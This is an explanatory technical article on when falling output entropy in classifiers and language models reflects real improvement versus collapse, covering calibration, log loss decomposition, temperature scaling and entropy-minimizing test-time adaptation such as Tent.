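# When lower output entropy signals alignment and when it signals collapse

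## What does it mean for a model's output entropy to fall?

Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. An image classifier computes a probability for every label, and a language model computes one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely. It usually falls when a language model revises its own answer, and when engineers adapt a model to new, unlabeled data. The answers sometimes improve as entropy falls, but sometimes the model becomes certain of its mistakes or gives the same answer to every input.

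Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia. The model first gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. The user asks it to check its work, and afterwards one city has a probability of 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each. The model's output is now more certain, but it is better only if the city with 0.9 is Canberra.

For a distribution $p$ over $K$ possible answers, the entropy that Claude Shannon defined in 1948 is

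$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i,$$

where an answer with zero probability adds nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Figures below are in nats. The first attempt at the Australian question has an entropy of 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23, or about 0.94.

| Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
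| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A revision that settles on Canberra has the same entropy as one that settles on Sydney, because the formula uses only the sizes of the probabilities and not whether each answer is correct.

### The quantities that share the name

An image classifier's entropy is easy to identify because the classifier produces one distribution per image. A language model produces a new distribution at every token, and researchers use "entropy" for several summaries of these distributions.

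Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution over the whole vocabulary at one step, and researchers often average it over a response. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from sequence surprisal, the average negative log probability of the tokens the model produced. The two measures can rank responses differently, and neither is the probability that a response is correct.

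The entropy of a whole response covers every text the model might write. By the chain rule of probability it is a sum of token entropies,

$$H(Y_1,\dots,Y_N \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[H(Y_t \mid x, Y_{<t})\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the average runs over everything the model could have written before token $t$. Long responses therefore tend to have more entropy than short ones. Researchers often divide by length to compensate, which amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out. That is a poor assumption for trivia questions, where a long answer is often a sign of trouble.

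Token entropy and response entropy can both fall without the model's answer becoming any less random. Take a model that replies to a yes-or-no question in two tokens, an opening word and a verdict. It chooses among four openings with equal probability, then between yes and no with equal probability. The token entropies are 1.39 and 0.69, an average of 1.04. If further training makes the model use the same opening every time, average token entropy drops to 0.35 and response entropy drops from 2.08 to 0.69. The model is still equally likely to say yes or no, so the entropy of the verdict stays at 0.69. If the model also learns to put eight tokens of fixed text in front, average token entropy drops to 0.07, and the entropy of the verdict is still unchanged. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason in text about images, computes one average over the full response and a separate one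 over the answer tokens.

Entropy over final answers avoids the problem of wording. The researcher samples the model several times and counts how often each final answer appears. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describes a small model that answered a multiple-choice question with the letter D at a token entropy of 0.000. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, an answer entropy of 1.33, which is the maximum for five samples and four possible letters. The correct answer was B. The example illustrates why token entropy and answer entropy should be distinguished, but its numbers are suspect. Mudgal reports that tokens in such short replies have probabilities above 0.999, and drew the samples with a setting that discards the least likely tokens. Under that setting, a letter with such a high probability would come up every time, so the token entropy and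 the samples can hardly come from the same distribution. Each test also used only 20 to 50 questions.

Counting matching answers works for letters and numbers but not for ordinary sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues therefore introduced semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy over groups. A second, smaller language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and if they do, they go in the same group. In the paper's example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when all three are counted separately and 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped. When the researchers checked 300 of the groupings by hand, the smaller model was right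 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Answers can still be grouped incorrectly, which makes the entropy wrong too. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested standard comparison tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Models trained to judge implication gave an average similarity of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same content. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Splitting answers with the same meaning into separate groups makes a model look more uncertain than it is. If contradictory answers such as Paris and Madrid are grouped together, entropy can be low even when the model is uncertain.

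Even when the samples are grouped perfectly by meaning, semantic entropy measures only how much they agree. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) estimates each meaning's probability as its share of the samples, and notes that a consistently wrong model has a semantic entropy of zero. Mudgal found something close to this in Gemma3-1B, a small Google model that had almost no semantic entropy on any of five tests yet answered only 40% to 65% of the questions correctly.

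All the quantities so far concern one input at a time. Marginal entropy concerns many. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, average a classifier's predictions over a batch of $B$ images to get $\bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i p_i$, and compare the entropy of that average with the average entropy of the single predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i).$$

The difference $I$ is the mutual information between the image and the predicted class. It is large when predictions are confident and vary from image to image. For a batch of two cats and two dogs, the quantities behave as follows.

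| Predictions for the four images | Average entropy per image | Marginal entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 50% cat, 50% dog | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two certainly cat, two certainly dog | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All four certainly cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier that separates cats from dogs and the one that calls everything a cat both have zero entropy per image, but they differ in marginal entropy. Marginal entropy also has limits. A classifier that swaps the two labels would score as well as a perfect one, and zero marginal entropy is the right result for a batch that contains only cats.

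### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Confidence is the probability that a model gives to the answer it ranks first. Calibration is the agreement between the two. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

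where $\hat Y$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the departure from this ideal. The researcher sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

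Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and makes another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in these two bins are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The gap between overall confidence (78%) and overall accuracy (71%) is only 0.07, because underconfidence in the second bin partly offsets overconfidence in the first. ECE includes both errors, though its value depends on how the researcher draws the bins.

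ECE needs a number between 0 and 1 that purports to be a probability, and entropy is no such number. Rank calibration gets around this by asking only whether surer answers are better on average, whatever the stated level. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, write $\text{reg}(u)$ for the average correctness of outputs with uncertainty $u$. A measure is rank-calibrated if $\text{reg}(u)$ falls steadily as $u$ rises. Their rank-calibration error compares each output's place in the order of uncertainty with its place in the order of expected correctness:

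$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Bigl[\bigl|P(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)) - P(U' \le U)\bigr|\Bigr],$$

with $U'$ an independent draw of the same uncertainty measure. The two-bin model above passes this test despite its ECE of 0.11, since its surer answers are right more often (75% against 65%).

Conversely, a model can have a low ECE but a high rank-calibration error. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whatever its confidence, and its confidence varies at random between 69% and 71%. Its ECE is close to zero, but its rank-calibration error is 1/2 because the variation in confidence is unrelated to which answers are right. Huang and colleagues prove that the two errors can take any pair of values above zero and up to 1/2. A good score on one therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other, though a perfectly calibrated confidence is also rank-calibrated.

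Their experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat are a reason to choose an uncertainty measure carefully, because the measure with the lower rank-calibration error changed with the question set. On one set, semantic entropy had a much lower error than the negative log probability of the response (0.069 against 0.211). On another, semantic entropy had the higher error (0.210 against 0.053).

These scores compare answers across many questions, but a model revising an answer is choosing among candidates for a single question. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with good overall calibration often do poorly at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. A model can rightly be much more confident about easy questions than hard ones even though its confidence doesn't help it decide between Sydney and Canberra.

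Unlike entropy, log loss depends on which answer is correct. It is $-\log p(\text{correct answer})$, averaged over questions, so confident errors raise it sharply. The first attempt at the Australian question has a log loss of 0.92, since Canberra had a probability of 0.4. Log loss falls to 0.11 if the revision settles on Canberra and rises to 3.00 if it settles on Sydney, but the entropy is 0.39 in both cases. In expectation, log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Even so, log loss can get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier whose error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a period of training when its log loss rose.

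### Alignment, collapse and the case in between

In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Here it means, more narrowly, that a model's outputs move toward the correct answer or the stated goal. This has to be checked against something other than the model's own confidence, such as an answer key, a program's tests, or a human reader's judgment. The external check matters because some researchers hold that self-correction works by lowering uncertainty, and a fall in uncertainty is not itself evidence that the outputs improved.

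A model has collapsed when its entropy is low because its outputs have narrowed to a few classes, answers or phrases regardless of the input, while its accuracy falls. A language model that gives the same number for every mathematics problem has collapsed. Identifying collapse requires comparing outputs across inputs, because a model that makes one confident mistake about Australia may still answer other questions differently and well.

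In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) report two cases in which the same procedure had opposite results. They trained a classifier to find tumors in tissue images from one hospital, then adjusted it on unlabeled images from other hospitals to lower the entropy of its predictions. At one of these hospitals, 49.8% of the images were normal, and the share the classifier labeled normal fell from 62.8% to 52.4%. This brought the share closer to the true one, though it doesn't prove that the classifier labeled the right images normal. At another hospital, 49.6% of the images were normal, but the share the classifier labeled normal rose from 85.0% to 100%, so it no longer reported any tumors.

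The same researchers found a more extreme case with photographs in 1,000 categories, blurred by artificial fog. Geysers made up 0.2% of the photographs, but the classifier labeled 25.5% of them "geyser" before adjustment and 99.3% afterwards.

Entropy can also fall while the ranking of the answers stays the same. The simplest way to do this is to lower the temperature, a number $T$ that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 lowers entropy and a temperature above 1 raises it, but neither changes the ranking. With $T = 0.1$, the probabilities in the first attempt at the Australian question become about 0.90 for Sydney and 0.10 for Canberra. Entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.32, and Sydney is still the top answer.

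Such a change can help or hurt calibration, depending on whether the model was underconfident or overconfident. The classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were mostly overconfident, so raising entropy improved their calibration. For one 110-layer network, tuning the temperature on labeled images cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any answers. But accuracy stays the same only if the user always takes the top answer. A user who samples from the model instead would get Canberra 40% of the time at the original temperature and about 10% of the time at $T = 0.1$.

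## When should a more confident model be a better one?

A fall in entropy is an improvement if the model is calibrated before and after. A calibrated model's average entropy equals its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answers.

To derive this, take all the questions for which a model produces the same list of probabilities $q = (q_1,\dots,q_K)$, and let $c_k$ be the share of those questions whose correct answer is $k$. Their average log loss is

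$$-\sum_k c_k \log q_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k c_k \log c_k}_{H(c)} + \underbrace{\sum_k c_k \log \frac{c_k}{q_k}}_{\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,q)}.$$

The term $H(c)$ is the entropy of the true frequencies. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model's probabilities match those frequencies and positive if they don't. In a calibrated model they match, which leaves $H(q)$, the entropy of the model's own output. Averaging over all the lists the model produces gives

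$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_Y] = \mathbb{E}[H(q)],$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer.

Calibration has to hold here for every probability in the list, while Guo and colleagues' definition covers only the top answer. Suppose a model always gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The top answer is correct 60% of the time, and otherwise the correct answer is always the one with 0.1. The model is calibrated on its top answer, yet its log loss is 1.23 and its entropy is 0.90. This gap can't occur with only two possible answers, because the top probability determines the other.

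### The parts of log loss

Much of this theory comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters can check long archives of predictions against what happened. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, splits a forecast's expected score into three terms. For log loss they are

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_Y] = H(Y) - I(Y;q) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,q)].$$

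$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty of someone who knows only how common each answer is overall. $I(Y;q)$, the resolution, is the mutual information between the model's output and the correct answer. The last term is the calibration error.

For a calibrated model the last term is zero, so average entropy equals $H(Y) - I(Y;q)$. $H(Y)$ depends only on the questions, so if average entropy falls by 0.1 nats while the model stays calibrated, its output carries exactly 0.1 nats more information about the correct answer.

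A perfectly calibrated model can still be uninformative, as in this weather example adapted from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026). Half of all mornings are cloudy, and it rains after 90% of them. The other half are clear, and it rains after 10% of them. A model that forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling rainy days from dry ones. The table compares it with three more confident models.

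| Forecast of rain | Entropy | Resolution | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% if cloudy, 10% if clear | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 90% every day | 0.325 | 0 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 10% if cloudy, 90% if clear | 0.325 | 0.368 | 1.758 | 2.083 |

All three confident models have the same entropy, but only the one that uses the sky correctly has a lower log loss than the useless forecast. The model with the reversed forecasts carries as much information as the correct one, and anyone with a record of past weather could fix it by swapping its two forecasts. A similar fix wouldn't help the 90%-every-day model, because its forecast is the same on cloudy and clear mornings.

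Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also divide the uncertainty that remains after the forecast:

$$H(Y) - I(Y;q) = I(Y;X \mid q) + H(Y \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the input. $I(Y;X \mid q)$ is information in the input that the model's output leaves out. $H(Y \mid X)$ is irreducible without more data about each case, and in the weather example it is 0.325. A calibrated model's average entropy can't go below this floor, so a model that does go below it must be miscalibrated. Unfortunately the floor is zero for questions like the capital of Australia, where the question settles the answer. The split also limits what a model can gain by revising its answer without new information. Apart from better calibration, it can gain only what its first output left out.

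A model can become more informative without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It then learns to separate easy questions, which it answers with 90% confidence, from equally common hard ones, which it answers with 50%. If it stays calibrated, average entropy and log loss both fall from 0.611 to 0.509. Accuracy is still 70%, but the model's confidence is now a better guide to which answers to trust.

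### Sharpness subject to calibration

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, and unlike calibration, it can be measured without knowing the outcome. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces a similar rule to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983.

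Gneiting and colleagues illustrated the rule with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster used the current state of the simulated atmosphere, and another used only the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both passed a standard calibration check, and their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time. But the informed forecaster's intervals were narrower, averaging 3.29 units against 4.65, and its log loss was lower (1.41 against 1.75).

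Choosing the sharpest model that passes a calibration check works only as well as the check itself. As Gneiting and colleagues point out, a forecaster who passes a weak check can be sharper than the ideal one. One weak check only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of each outcome. In the weather example, a model could pass it by forecasting certain rain on a random half of days and certain dry weather on the rest. Its forecasts would have zero entropy and be right half the time, yet the rule would favor it over the model that bases its forecasts on the sky.

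### From 60% to 90% confidence

If a model is not calibrated, a gain in information may or may not outweigh the added calibration error. With two possible answers, a model with confidence $p$ and accuracy $a$ has a log loss of

$$L = -a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p).$$

Take a calibrated model with 60% confidence and raise its confidence to 90%.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
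| 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.325 | 0.984 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Entropy falls by the same amount whether or not accuracy improves. At 90% confidence, the log loss is $2.303 - 2.197a$, where $a$ is accuracy, so accuracy must reach about 74% to match the original loss of 0.673. If accuracy rises only to 70%, the model answers more questions correctly but its log loss worsens to 0.765. Lowering its confidence to 70% would cut the loss to 0.611, so its predictions are more informative than before, and the higher loss comes from overconfidence.

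The break-even point also depends on the score. It is about 71% under the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A model that reached 73% accuracy would therefore have improved by the Brier score but got worse by the other score.

The starting point matters too. With accuracy held fixed, the effect of a small rise in confidence is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-a}{p(1-p)}.$$

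If a model's confidence is below its accuracy, sharpening alone can lower its log loss. A model that is right 90% of the time at 60% confidence has a log loss of 0.551, and raising its confidence to 90% cuts that to 0.325 without changing any answers. Any sharpening raises an overconfident model's log loss. Too much sharpening can also hurt an underconfident model. If it is right 70% of the time, going from 60% to 90% confidence raises its log loss from 0.632 to 0.765.

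Some language models start out underconfident and others overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models, which have learned only to predict text, were calibrated over the meanings of their answers but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Models further trained to follow instructions were typically overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites Leng and colleagues for one possible cause, which is that the reward models used in such training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Guo and colleagues describe another cause of overconfidence in image classifiers. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising confidence.

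Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on the subject. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models from 2025 that stated their confidence in words tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident on a set of science questions. The same amount of sharpening could therefore help on the science questions but hurt on the logic puzzles.

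Open-ended text is a harder case. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of text that models generated with the models' log loss on human text. Base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer, because each mistake became part of the context for the next token. Lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised log loss, even though the excess entropy looks like underconfidence. This is probably because log loss is measured with human text as the context, where the model's own mistakes haven't accumulated and its probabilities didn't need sharpening. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised log loss, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

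A model's average entropy can equal its average log loss even if the model isn't calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can offset underconfidence on others. Suppose a model answers half its questions with 90% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and answers the other half with 70% confidence and gets 83% right. Its average entropy and average log loss are both about 0.468 nats.

### Lowering the temperature

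Lowering the temperature adds confidence and no information. If the model's raw scores are $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the probabilities at temperature $T$ are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

The ratio $p_i/p_j = e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}$ is above 1 whenever $z_i > z_j$, whatever the temperature, so the ranking never changes.

To see what happens to entropy, write $\beta = 1/T$ and let $\bar z$ be the average score under $p$. Substituting the probabilities into the entropy formula gives $H = \log Z - \beta \bar z$. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\bar z$, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows, and the derivative of $\bar z$ is the variance of the scores. Two terms cancel and leave $dH/d\beta = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$, or in terms of temperature

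$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(z)}{T^3} \ge 0.$$

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves the same formula for the attention weights inside a language model. Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy unless all the scores are equal.

In the two-answer case, a temperature of about 0.18 raises confidence from 60% to 90%. Accuracy stays at 60% and log loss rises to 0.984. Raising the temperature again would recover the original probabilities, so resolution is unchanged and the whole increase in log loss is calibration error. This makes temperature a useful control in experiments.

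Lowering the temperature is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of options only within a single distribution. A language model applies the temperature at every token, which can change its most common final answer. For example, a model might begin its reasoning in one of three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If the first always leads to "no" and the other two to "yes", the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.6. At a temperature near zero, it almost always begins the first way and answers "no".

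### The low-density assumption

Reducing entropy can add information if the unlabeled data contain a clue to where the classes lie. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, had some labeled examples and usually many more unlabeled ones. They chose the model parameters $\theta$ that maximize

$$\sum_{\text{labeled}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabeled}} H\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr),$$

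where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. A classifier is least certain about inputs near the boundary between classes. Minimizing entropy therefore pushes the boundary away from regions dense with examples and into the gaps between them. This helps if each class forms its own cluster, which is the low-density assumption. A boundary beyond all the data would lower entropy even further by putting every input in one class, but the labeled examples count against it.

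Grandvalet and Bengio stress that the benefit of minimizing entropy on unlabeled examples comes from the assumption that the classes are well separated. Without some link between inputs and labels, unlabeled examples contribute nothing to the likelihood. They also had to penalize abrupt changes in the classifier's output, because a boundary that twists between individual examples can have low entropy at every one of them without following a real gap between classes.

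In tests on two artificial clusters, the average error was 14.9% with the labeled examples alone, 14.1% with the entropy term and 10.4% when all the labels were known. Unlabeled examples helped most when the classes barely overlapped. Another test kept the clusters but ran the true boundary through the middle of each one, so the assumption that the boundary lies between clusters was false. The entropy term still did almost no harm, because its weight $\lambda$ was chosen using held-out labeled examples and ended up close to zero. A model that adapts without labels can't use this safeguard, because it has no labeled examples for choosing $\lambda$.

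### Identical outputs, different labels

We cannot tell from the model's outputs alone whether the assumption holds. On a batch of unlabeled images, any classifier's outputs would be the same whether its top answers were all correct or all wrong. So would everything computed from those outputs, including entropy, marginal entropy and the agreement between repeated samples.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that determining a model's accuracy on new inputs requires assumptions that specify how the new labels depend on those inputs. This holds even with complete knowledge of the labeled training distribution and of the new inputs.

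This ambiguity can arise in ordinary settings, as a medical example similar to one of theirs shows. Suppose half the patients in the training data have flu, and that 90% of flu patients cough but only 30% of the others do. A classifier that predicts flu for everyone who coughs, and no one else, is right 80% of the time. At a new clinic, 78% of patients cough. The classifier's outputs are the same whatever the reason for the increase, but its accuracy is not. If flu is more common there and its symptoms are the same, the classifier is right 86% of the time. If coughing is more common for some other reason, and a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before, it is right 78% of the time.

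Entropy can still help estimate accuracy when it is checked against labeled data. Garg and colleagues choose an entropy threshold on labeled data so that the share of predictions below it equals the classifier's accuracy. The share below the same threshold on new data is then their estimate of accuracy there. Across many kinds of changed images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method assumes that the classifier stays fixed. Lowering the temperature after setting the threshold would push more predictions below it and raise the estimated accuracy without changing any answers. Training a model on its own certainty carries a similar risk. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

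## Why does minimizing entropy at first make image classifiers more accurate?

An image classifier often loses accuracy when new images differ from the ones it learned from, for example because of fog or a different camera. Test-time adaptation updates the trained classifier on the new images as they arrive, without labels and usually without the original training data. *TENT* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test-time adaptation method whose only training signal is the entropy of the classifier's own predictions. Unlike Grandvalet and Bengio's method, Tent has no labeled examples to guide it, yet it reduced errors on many kinds of damaged images. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), most methods for adapting to changing streams of images build on this entropy loss.

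### How Tent adapts a classifier

Tent changes only the normalization layers, which put the network's internal features on a common scale. For a feature with value $x$, such a layer computes

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A classifier normally uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training images. Tent replaces them with the values for the current batch of new images. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the average entropy of the batch's $B$ predictions:

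$$L(\gamma,\beta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr).$$

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Everything else stays fixed, including the final layer, which converts features into class scores. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update every parameter, the classifier never did better than without adaptation.

For each batch, Tent makes predictions, computes the gradient of $L$ and takes one step, which affects only the predictions for later batches. It needs batches because it could trivially minimize the entropy for a single image by giving all the probability to the class that already ranks first. The same scales and shifts apply to every image in a batch, so Tent can't adjust each prediction separately. It could still reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label.

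### How much the entropy step adds

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on standard sets of photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C has 10 classes and CIFAR-100-C has 100. The table gives error rates at the highest severity. The last row shows a different test, in which a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers had to read handwritten digits.

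| New images | No adaptation | New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On the damaged photographs, most of the improvement came from the new $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which involve no entropy minimization. The entropy step accounted for only 3.0 of the 26.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.3 of the 29.9 on CIFAR-100-C, but for 5.7 of the 8.2 points on the handwritten digits. On ImageNet-C, a larger set with 1,000 classes, the entropy step cut the error rate from 49.9% to 44.0%, averaged over all levels of severity.

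*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) repeated the comparison on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. New normalization statistics raised average accuracy by 12.17 points and Tent raised it by 13.29, so the entropy step added about one point. Both methods lowered accuracy in a few mild conditions, such as light fog, where the original classifier was already at least 90% accurate and had little to gain.

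Tent can also fail when the data changes a lot. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### The premise that surer predictions are more often right

Wang and colleagues chose to minimize entropy because predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on CIFAR-100-C. They concluded that certainty could replace labels.

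But a small step that lowers the entropy of one prediction favors whichever class already leads. It changes the raw score of class $i$ in proportion to

$$p_i\,(\log p_i + H).$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for fox. A small gradient step on the logits to reduce entropy changes them in proportion to 0.125, 0.011 and −0.136, respectively. This widens the gap between cat and dog, even if the image shows a dog.

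A simple explanation for Tent's success is that it learns mostly from the images the classifier already gets right. The classifier's predictions on these images are more certain on average, and it uses the same scales and shifts for every image. Making these predictions even more certain could therefore adjust the network to the noise in a way that also corrects some of the uncertain predictions.

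Wang and colleagues' own results support this only modestly. Entropy and log loss both fell in most of the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C, but the rank correlation between the two changes across conditions was only 0.22, so a larger fall in entropy did not reliably predict a larger fall in log loss.

### Adapting without the correct images

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested the simple account by removing from the adaptation data every image that the classifier initially got right. They used ImageNet photographs with a moderate amount of random noise, split into one set for adaptation and another for measuring accuracy. In stricter versions of the adaptation set, they removed every image whose true label was among the classifier's top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 initial guesses. They then ran Tent on each version for 1,000 steps.

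| Images removed before adaptation | Gain in accuracy on the other set |
|---|---|
| None | 12.38 points |
| True label ranked first | 10.50 points |
| True label in the top ten | 7.88 points |

The classifier initially got 45% of the images right. It was also more confident about these images, with an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.84 for the whole set, which implies about 3.65 for the rest. When Press and colleagues removed them, Tent kept 85% of its gain, even though the classifier had initially misclassified every remaining image. They also removed images by entropy, whether or not the classifier got them right, and found that removing many of the lowest-entropy images reduced Tent's gain only slightly.

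Surer predictions are more often right in these data, but this isn't the main reason Tent works. The correctly classified images seem to help somewhat, since the gain shrank as the removals became stricter, although part of that loss may come from having fewer and harder images to adapt to. The remaining images were all misclassified at the start. Once Tent had corrected some of them, they could help in later steps as correctly classified images, but the first corrections still need another explanation.

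Tent probably improves accuracy partly by adapting the classifier to the corruption rather than to particular images. Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier to one set of corrupted images and tested it on another set of the same size. Its error rate was within 0.1 points of the rate it reached when adapted to the test images themselves.

It may also help that the wrong answers didn't favor any one class. Nielen and colleagues ran Tent on the same type and level of noise with a similar network. The label predicted most often after adaptation made up 0.1% of the true labels, 0.2% of the predictions before adaptation and 0.3% afterwards. If errors are spread this thinly over 1,000 classes, no single wrong class has much effect on the shared scales and shifts.

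### Tighter clusters, then drift

Press and colleagues attribute both the early gains and the later losses in accuracy to changes in the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before the final layer, and similar images tend to have embeddings close together. As Tent lowers entropy, the embeddings gather into tighter and better-separated clusters. According to Nielen and colleagues, this happens because images with similar embeddings get similar gradients, so their embeddings move as a group.

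Moving embeddings toward their average can correct mistakes. As a simplified example, suppose embeddings lie on a line, and the final layer labels everything above zero a dog and everything below zero a cat. Four noisy pictures of dogs have embeddings at −1, 1, 2 and 2, so the classifier gets three right. If each embedding moves 60% of the way toward their average of 1, they end up at 0.2, 1, 1.4 and 1.4, and the classifier gets all four right.

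Suppose the whole group had first drifted down by 1.5, to −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The classifier gets two right, and the average is −0.5. The same tightening moves the pictures to −1.3, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.1, and the classifier now mislabels all four as cats. Tightening helps only if the group's average is on the correct side of the boundary.

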